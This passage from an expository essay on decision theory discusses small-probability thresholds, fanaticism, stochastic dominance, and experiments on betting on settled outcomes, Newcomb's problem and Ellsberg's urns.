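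Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't count on rare wins to make up for frequent losses. Nicholas Smith instead starts from the agreed view that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Since nobody can work out probabilities with perfect precision, he thinks a reasonable rule must also let people ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the new threshold would need the same margin of error. People could then ignore anything below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually everything. He also notes that Smith prefers a threshold that varies from bet to bet. When a bet has a finite number of possible results, Smith sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, so it would not rule out the mugger's offer.

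Threshold rules have a more practical difficulty with risks that people can divide into parts. Suppose a factory owner ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000. Her factory has a 1-in-1,000 probability of exploding this year, so she should take the risk seriously. Then an engineer lists a thousand valves, each with a one-in-a-million probability of causing the explosion. If she considers the valves one at a time, she will ignore every one of them, and therefore the whole risk, although nothing in the factory has changed.

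*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists this dependence on how people describe the world as one of several faults in excluding improbable states. People who exclude such states also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which every outcome is improbable. A computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If the range contains ten million numbers, she wins about $5 million on average and has one chance in ten million of losing a dollar. She should obviously play. But each result has a probability of one in ten million, so if she used the factory owner's threshold, she would have to ignore them all.

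Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call "tail discounting". A result's weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing at least that badly, rather than on the probability of that exact result. Only the extreme ends of the range get almost no weight, and they still break ties. Pruss's player can then count nearly all her possible winnings. The factory owner can count the explosion, because an outcome that bad has a probability of 1 in 1,000 whichever valve causes it.

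The repair does not help when the small risks belong to separate decisions. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Someone who ignored risks of that size would never look, and over 30,000 crossings she would have about a 3% chance of being killed. She could avoid this by applying the threshold to a lifetime of crossings instead of to each one, but she would then need a reason to stop at her own lifetime and not include the crossings of everyone in her city, where the combined risk is larger.

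People can also easily overestimate how much a threshold excludes. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do because so many people may live in it. Critics sometimes compare longtermism to Pascal's mugging, since both can involve a vast number of lives and a small probability of helping them. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", points out that people now apply it to almost any appeal to high stakes, even though high stakes do not show that a probability is low. A threshold is relevant only when the probability is low.

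### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. They begin with a woman on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

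| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

If she accepts every exchange, she will almost certainly die that night. A theory that recommends this is "reckless", meaning it would give up any certain good for a tiny probability of a large enough one. A "timid" theory lets her stop somewhere, but at that point no increase in the prize, however great, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. She can avoid both kinds of theory only by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Unlike "taller than", "better than" would then not be transitive. The argument also works with other numbers. If some larger prize always makes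 up for a slight loss of probability, a chain of exchanges leads from certainty to a probability as small as anyone likes.

Expected value is reckless if each extra happy year is worth as much as the last, and timid if the total value of happy years has a maximum. Timidity has strange results even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose that ten billion happy years come very close to the maximum, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can make the first bet better. Tail discounting avoids this result, but it treats 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below its threshold as no better than a single life with a probability just above it.

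The St Petersburg gamble raises a different problem for recklessness. It pays 2 units with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who had just won a million units, or any other amount, should therefore want to swap it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must rank some gamble of this kind above each of the gamble's possible results, unless the theory gives up an even more basic principle of dominance. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any probability of an infinite reward to a certain finite reward of any size, as in Pascal's wager.

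### Lives in other galaxies

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the view with Utopia and Mega Utopia. On this view, however good Utopia is, a tiny probability of Mega Utopia is better than a guaranteed Utopia if Mega Utopia is good enough. In Wilkinson's own example, $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for speculative research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research would almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny probability of making infinitely many happy lives possible. His argument for preferring such long shots doesn't assume that people should maximize expected value.

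He argues in part that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cites one study in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in a million is effectively zero. They show less about the mugger, since the people in the studies neglected risks thousands of times larger and well worth insuring against.

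He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept that either doubling all the payoffs can change which of two bets is better, or the ranking is extremely sensitive to minute differences in probability. They must also accept that what happened in ancient Egypt may affect what someone should do now. Beckstead and Thomas give the clearest example of this kind of dependence. If the total value of the world has a maximum, then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value if enough good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

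This is a serious objection for anyone drawn to rule (3), which ignores differences that a choice cannot influence. The inhabitants of those galaxies are equally well off whether or not the people on Earth stay poor, so it seems a chooser should be able to leave them out of the comparison.

Tarsney (2019) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that distant galaxies do matter to decisions, because we know so little about them. Under his principle, stochastic dominance, we should prefer one option to another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. This is close to Bradley's reason for preferring the lottery ticket that paid on white balls. Like Bradley's principle, it cannot by itself rank a certain 4 units against a 50% chance of 10.

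But someone who cares about the total value of the world has to add those units to the value of everything else in it, and she has very little idea what that is. Suppose her best guess for the rest of the world is 0, and for every 20 units further from 0 in either direction, the probability of a value at least that extreme halves. The table uses these invented figures to compare three options. The third, a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units, has the highest expected value.

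| Total value of the world | With 4 for certain | With a ½ chance of 10 | With a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least −40 | 89.1% | 89.3% | 87.5% |
| at least 0 | 56.5% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| at least 40 | 14.4% | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| at least 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0001% |

The one-half chance of 10 now beats the certain 4 at every level, including those not in the table, so she should take it. The long shot is better only at enormous totals and worse at ordinary ones, so stochastic dominance leaves her free to refuse it even though its expected value is higher. Tarsney shows that, in general, an option with a higher expected value comes to dominate with enough background uncertainty, but this is harder when its advantage depends on a smaller probability of a larger payoff.

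His theory explains, without a fixed threshold, why people should usually follow expected value and may still turn the mugger away. But the uncertainty has to be about something the chooser values, so the argument works better for people who care about the whole world than for someone who cares only about her own savings. The theory would also require a chooser who was much more uncertain about the rest of the world to accept gambles with smaller chances of success. This means her obligations would still depend on distant galaxies, though only through her uncertainty about them.

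### A hundred heads in a row

The chance restriction gives a much shorter answer to the mugger, with no need to choose a threshold or decide how finely to divide a risk. Whether he has magical powers is already settled, and not by a chance process, so his promise counts for nothing under rule (1) or rule (2).

But the restriction also dismisses dangers for which there is good evidence. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid and calculate that it has a 2% probability of hitting the Earth in ten years. Its present course already fixes whether it will hit, so the 2% comes from errors in their measurements. Rule (2) gives the impact no weight, as with the house fire in a deterministic world. People could prepare for the impact under Buffon's threshold of one in ten thousand, because 2% is above it.

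Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes another case that the restriction gets wrong. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it in return for someone's pocket change. Most people would pay her even if they thought she was probably lying. A shifty man promises, for the same price, to prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension by magic. Kaczmarek thinks people may ignore outlandish possibilities, including the man's offer. But the warlord's honesty is no more a matter of chance than the man's, so rule (2) cannot distinguish the two offers.

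The restriction also allows gambles that a threshold would exclude. Suppose a woman with 50 happy years ahead of her can exchange them for a bet on 100 tosses of a fair coin. If every toss lands heads, she gets 10⁴⁰ happy years, and otherwise she dies at once. The chance of 100 heads is about one in 10³⁰, so the bet has an expected value of nearly eight billion years. The results of these future tosses are a matter of chance, so the prize counts in full under both rules. If she values every year equally, taking the bet maximizes expected value. The devil could run his tickets on radioactive decay in the same way, and the choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity would be just as hard. Beckstead and Thomas often speak of chances for convenience, but they think the probabilities in their argument are strictly a matter of evidence, though the argument works equally well with either.

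Rule (4), which concerns the evidence for a probability, does separate the mugger from the coins. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that very small probabilities can sometimes be too poorly supported to use, and that this is a good reason to treat them as zero. Suppose someone can say only that her credence in the man with the magic spell is between zero and one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then between zero and 1,000. The better choice changes across that range, as it did for some of Pascal's readers, so she has no firm reason to pay. The asteroid's 2% has much better support, and so does the warlord's promise if people know something about how warlords behave.

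Rule (4) gives no reason to refuse the bet on 100 heads, because anyone can calculate their probability. A woman who would rather keep her 50 years has to stop following expected value at such small probabilities, or value later years less than earlier ones, even though every toss is a genuine chance process.

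## How people bet on settled and unsettled outcomes

The chance restriction is appealing partly because betting on a settled fact can feel odd. If it feels odd because the fact is settled, people should be reluctant to bet on a die that has already landed, even when nobody has seen it. Rothbart and Snyder tested this in 1970 by asking people to bet on a die roll. Some participants bet before rolling and others bet after rolling but before seeing the die, as Heath and Tversky report in *Preference and Belief* (1991). Those who bet first were more confident and staked significantly more money, although both groups were equally likely to guess right.

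### Guessing before and after the die lands

In three studies, Brun and Teigen (1990), *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, found that most people would rather guess the roll of a die, the sex of a child or the winner of a match before the event than after it. Heath and Tversky let 184 people choose between guessing whether a randomly selected stock would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing, without checking a newspaper, whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. A correct guess won $5 either way, and 67% chose tomorrow. *Uncertainty Revisited*, a law review article, treats it as well established that people bet more readily on a future toss than on a past one.

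But many of these experiments asked people only to imagine the event. Robinson, Pendle and colleagues (2009), in *Guessing imagined and live chance events*, compared imagined throws of a die with real ones. When 71 undergraduates and 28 older adults imagined throwing a die out of sight, both groups preferred to guess before the throw. With a real die, children, 15-year-olds and a group of 17 adults all preferred to guess after it had landed. Beck, McColgan and colleagues (2011) report in *Imagining What Might Be* that 95% of the five- and six-year-olds did so.

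The players had practised both ways before choosing, and a lucky guess in practice might have influenced them. *Guessing Chance Events*, by Rowley, McColgan and colleagues, therefore excludes from some groups the players who had guessed correctly in only one of the two practice games. Including them did not change the pattern.

Seventeen adults is a small group, and a later experiment did not find the same reversal. Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011), in *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences*, used five pens that looked identical but had different coloured ink. Either the participant or the experimenter picked a pen and drew a circle behind a screen, and the participant won a chocolate for guessing the circle's colour correctly. Of the 124 adults who picked their own pens, 79 chose to guess before picking. The 65 who watched the experimenter do it had no clear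 preference about when to guess.

| Situation | Participants | Preferred time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined throw of a die | 99 adults | before |
| Real throw of a die | 17 adults | after |
| Circle drawn with a pen they picked | 124 adults | before |
| Circle drawn by the experimenter | 65 adults | no clear preference |

In all four situations, the outcome was just as settled at the later guessing point, so settledness alone does not explain the preference. Participants also didn't have to consider a settled bet worthless to choose to guess first. Someone who made that choice may have valued the other game almost as much.

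### Control, blame and imagination

Rothbart and Snyder thought people preferred to bet before a die was rolled because of an illusion of control. Someone about to roll a die may feel that she can influence the result, but she cannot feel this about a die that has already landed. Brun and Teigen think this explains only part of the preference, because people also preferred to guess beforehand when somebody else threw the die or when the question was the sex of a child. People also seem unlikely to feel in control of tomorrow's price of a random stock.

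Heath and Tversky propose that people are afraid of looking ignorant. A wrong guess about yesterday's price may seem embarrassing because somebody could already know it, while nobody can yet know tomorrow's. Brun and Teigen's participants also said that wrong guesses about past events made them more uncomfortable.

Unlike the chance restriction, this explanation implies that people who are worried about ignorance should be happy to bet on settled facts in subjects they know well. Heath and Tversky tested this by asking 55 students four-option questions about subjects such as history, geography and sports. The students stated how confident they were in each answer they picked, then chose between betting on it and betting on a lottery with the same probability of winning. They generally preferred the lottery when their confidence was below 65%, and their own answer when it was higher.

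Confident students preferred betting on whether their answers were right, which was already settled, to betting on a lottery decided by chance. The students who played for money were 60% confident on average but answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so bets on lotteries matched to their confidence would have won more often.

The pen results suggest that blame matters even when nobody has relevant knowledge. People who pick the pen may feel that they ought to know its colour. When the experimenter picked the pen but the participant drew the circle, 16 of 29 people preferred to guess afterwards. This suggests that picking the pen made the difference, although the comparison with people who did both fell just short of statistical significance. Harris and colleagues suggest that some people may also have suspected the experimenter of knowing the colours, which would be a good reason to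 guess first.

Children seem to have a different reason for their choices. Of 23 children who picked their own pens, 16 preferred to guess afterwards. Beck and colleagues think that once an outcome exists, children picture it so vividly that they mistake the picture for knowledge. To test this, they hid an object behind one of two doors and asked 29 children to make sure they caught it when it fell. The children did not know which door it was behind, so they needed to put a mat under each. Only eight always did so when they knew the object was a pom-pom, compared with 16 when they did not know what it was and so could not easily picture it. For many of these children, the settled outcome made them too willing to rely on a guess.

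### Newcomb's problem with ordinary people

Newcomb's problem tests a different reaction to a settled fact, because people who take one box may be acting as if they could still influence its contents. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky tried to exclude that idea by telling participants that a computer program had predicted their choices using an existing database. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 26 of the 40 participants took one box.

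Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the past without believing they can. Their diagnosis assumes that the only reason to take one box is to influence the prediction. Evidential decision theorists would disagree, since they think taking one box is worthwhile because it is evidence about what the box contains.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two newer experiments with opposite results. A game-show host offers a contestant $1,000, and a machine has already put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, only 31 of 92 did.

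The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The researchers told participants that the machine had collected its information before the show, recruited them through a different website, and asked them about all four combinations of choice and prediction rather than only the two in which the prediction was correct. The researchers suspect that the extra questions mattered most, because they reminded people that the machine could be wrong and that the money was either already in the account or not. The experiment cannot confirm this, since all three things changed together. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of the people recruited, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the results may not apply to people in general.

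The researchers also tested whether people who take both boxes care less about the past. They asked participants whether they would rather learn that a pleasant or painful experience was behind them or still to come. In the second experiment, 38% of those who took the $1,000 preferred pleasures to be in the future and pains in the past, compared with 42% of those who refused it. These results gave no sign that people took both boxes because they generally discount the past.

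Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing. In one condition, the instructions said that an AI system had set the contents of Box B based on its prediction of the participant's choice. In the other, a random device had set them.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Took one box |
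|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, computer predictor | 40 | 65% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, first version | 99 | 85% |
| *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, second version | 92 | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, AI | 100 | 41% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, random wheel | 100 | 26% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, AI | about 300 | 42–45% |
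| Naito and Shirado, second study, random device | about 300 | 15% |

Box B's contents were equally settled in both conditions, so the higher figures in the AI condition come from people's ideas about prediction. But between 15% and 26% of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box. Taking both boxes is the right choice in that case under both causal and evidential decision theory, so some of the people in the AI condition were probably confused too.

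Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI led people to treat their own choices as evidence. If the AI is right with probability R, the evidential expected value is 3R dollars for one box and 1 + 3(1 − R) dollars for both, so one box is better only if R is above two thirds. In the second study, people estimated on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which makes one box worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. Those who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Some of them may have trusted the AI enough to justify their choice, but evidential decision theory does not seem to explain why most of them took one box.

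The AI didn't actually predict anything. In the first study, the researchers always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who took only that box got $3 but would have got $4 by taking both. In another study, which had five rounds, Box B was always empty for half the participants. In the last round, about 31% of that group still took only Box B.

### Choosing before the result is known

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky link Newcomb's problem to mistakes people make when they do not know how something has turned out. They report an experiment using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by competing than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Players cooperated more often when they did not know the other player's response than when they knew it.

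*Non-consequential reasoning*, an encyclopedia article, describes people who were willing to play a gamble a second time if they knew they had won the first, and also if they knew they had lost, but not if they didn't know the result. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won the election, and so bought it without waiting for the result.

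*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests that people have different reasons for accepting after a win and after a loss. A winner might feel that she can afford to play again, while a loser might want her money back. Someone who does not know whether she won has neither reason clearly in mind, so she may refuse. She could correct this mistake by thinking through both possible results of the first gamble. Rule (1) would not help her, because following it means disregarding payoffs that depend on settled facts, and her mistake was not considering a settled fact carefully enough.

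How common a preference is does not show whether it is reasonable. If most patients felt that testing for an infection was pointless because they either already had it or didn't, the untreated ones would still suffer the same harm. But experiments can weaken an argument that relies on intuition. Someone who rejects bets on settled facts because they feel absurd should be less confident after learning that the feeling can depend on who picked the pen or whether the die is real. She then needs a reason that does not rely on the feeling, and the best place to look for one is in another kind of bet that people often avoid.

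### Ellsberg's two urns

Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 green ones. A second urn also contains 100 red and green balls, but the bettor doesn't know how many of each. She chooses an urn, names a colour and draws a ball without looking. She wins $20 if the ball is the colour she named. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name, and Heath and Tversky report that many experiments have confirmed this.

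No single set of credences fits these choices if the bettor cares only about the money. Let r be her credence that a ball from the second urn will be red, and g her credence that it will be green. If she would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, r is less than 0.5. If she has the same preference about green, g is also less than 0.5, so r + g is less than 1. But the ball must be red or green, so r + g must equal 1.

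Both draws are chance processes that have not happened yet, so the payoffs count under rules (1) and (2). The chance of drawing red from the second urn is already settled but unknown, because it depends on how many red balls are in the urn. Heath and Tversky explain the preference in the same way as the preference for betting on tomorrow's stock price. Somebody could know what is in the urn, and the bettor does not.

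She can also turn the second urn into a bet with a known chance by tossing a fair coin to choose her colour. If k of the 100 balls are red, her chance of winning is ½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100 = ½, whatever k is. She should then like this bet as much as one on the first urn. But once the coin lands, she is left with a bet on red or a bet on green, both of which she wanted to avoid. The same problem arose when a coin toss decided between tickets on a digit of pi. Ellsberg still thought it was reasonable to prefer known chances, while Howard Raiffa argued that this preference leads to incoherence.

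### Valuing chances for their own sake

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, defend people like Ellsberg's bettor by arguing that she may care about more than the prize. In one example, Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob does not particularly want the watch, but he is outraged. His father tosses a coin for it instead, and Bob is satisfied even if he loses, because he values having had a fair chance. In another example, a mountaineer does not want to be hurt, but would find a climb much less worthwhile if it involved no risk.

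Bob and the mountaineer both reject what Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, the view that once someone knows how things turned out, she should not care what the chances were. A critic could reply that Bob really wants fair treatment and the mountaineer really wants excitement. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that giving Bob a chance is part of treating him fairly, and that the mountaineer would not be content with an equally exciting simulation. The critic could also count "no watch after a fair toss" and "no watch and no toss" as different outcomes. But this makes the chance part of the outcome, so the critic concedes that the chance matters to Bob.

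Chance Neutrality is more important to expected value than it looks. Suppose a gamble has a known chance of winning. Its value to a person is

C(win | chances) × V(win and chances) + C(lose | chances) × V(lose and chances)

where C is her credence and V is how much she values something. By the Principal Principle, the two credences equal the chances. If Chance Neutrality is also true, "win and chances" is worth the same as simply winning, and "lose and chances" the same as simply losing. The formula then multiplies the value of each result by its chance and adds the products, which is the ordinary expected-utility rule. So someone who accepts the Principal Principle but thinks people may depart from that rule when they know the chances has to reject Chance Neutrality.

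Stefánsson and Bradley think people may reasonably depart from expected utility, because of a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, however rich she was. If her only reason is that extra money matters less to her as she gets richer, the eleventh dollar she could win must be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth dollar she could lose. The same is true when she is $21 richer, and again $21 after that, so the value of an extra dollar shrinks very quickly. She should therefore refuse to risk $145 on a fair coin even for an infinite amount of money. Stefánsson and Bradley think it is reasonable to refuse the small bet and absurd to refuse the large one. A defender of expected utility could answer that refusing the small bet is the mistake, since someone who turned down many such bets would probably end up poorer.

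If they are right, Ellsberg's bettor can have consistent credences. As an invented example, suppose she values a chance x of winning at x + 0.2x(1 − x), where the prize is worth 1 and winning nothing is worth 0. The second term is a bonus for an open chance, which is largest when x is one half and disappears when x is 0 or 1. For simplicity, suppose she knows that the second urn contains either 25 or 75 red balls. She bets on red, and the other bets pay the same prize.

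| Bet | Chances she considers possible | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with 50 red balls | 0.5, for certain | 0.55 |
| Urn with 25 or 75 red balls | 0.25 or 0.75, with credence ½ in each | (½ × 0.2875) + (½ × 0.7875) = 0.5375 |
| Tomorrow's coin | 0.5, for certain | 0.55 |
| Yesterday's coin, still unseen | 1 or 0, with credence ½ in each | (½ × 1) + (½ × 0) = 0.5 |
| A remote digit of pi | 1 or 0, with credence ½ in each | (½ × 1) + (½ × 0) = 0.5 |

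She prefers the first urn for either colour, although her credence in red is one half for both urns. She also prefers tomorrow's coin to yesterday's, whichever side she has to back. Like the man who traded the lottery-style ticket on a coin, she would accept less for her ticket once the coin had landed, but by then she would have had the open chance she was willing to pay for. If she agreed with Hoefer that yesterday's toss still has a one-half chance, and valued that chance the same way, both coins would be worth 0.55 to her.

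This preference is much milder than the chance restriction. She pays a little more for an unsettled bet, but a settled one still has half the value of the prize. A larger bonus would not change that, because the bonus is zero once the chance is 1 or 0. Stefánsson and Bradley allow people to depart from expected value only in how they value chances, and keep the ordinary rule for averaging over what people do not know. So on their theory the bet on yesterday's coin is worth exactly its expected value, though the bet on tomorrow's coin may not be.
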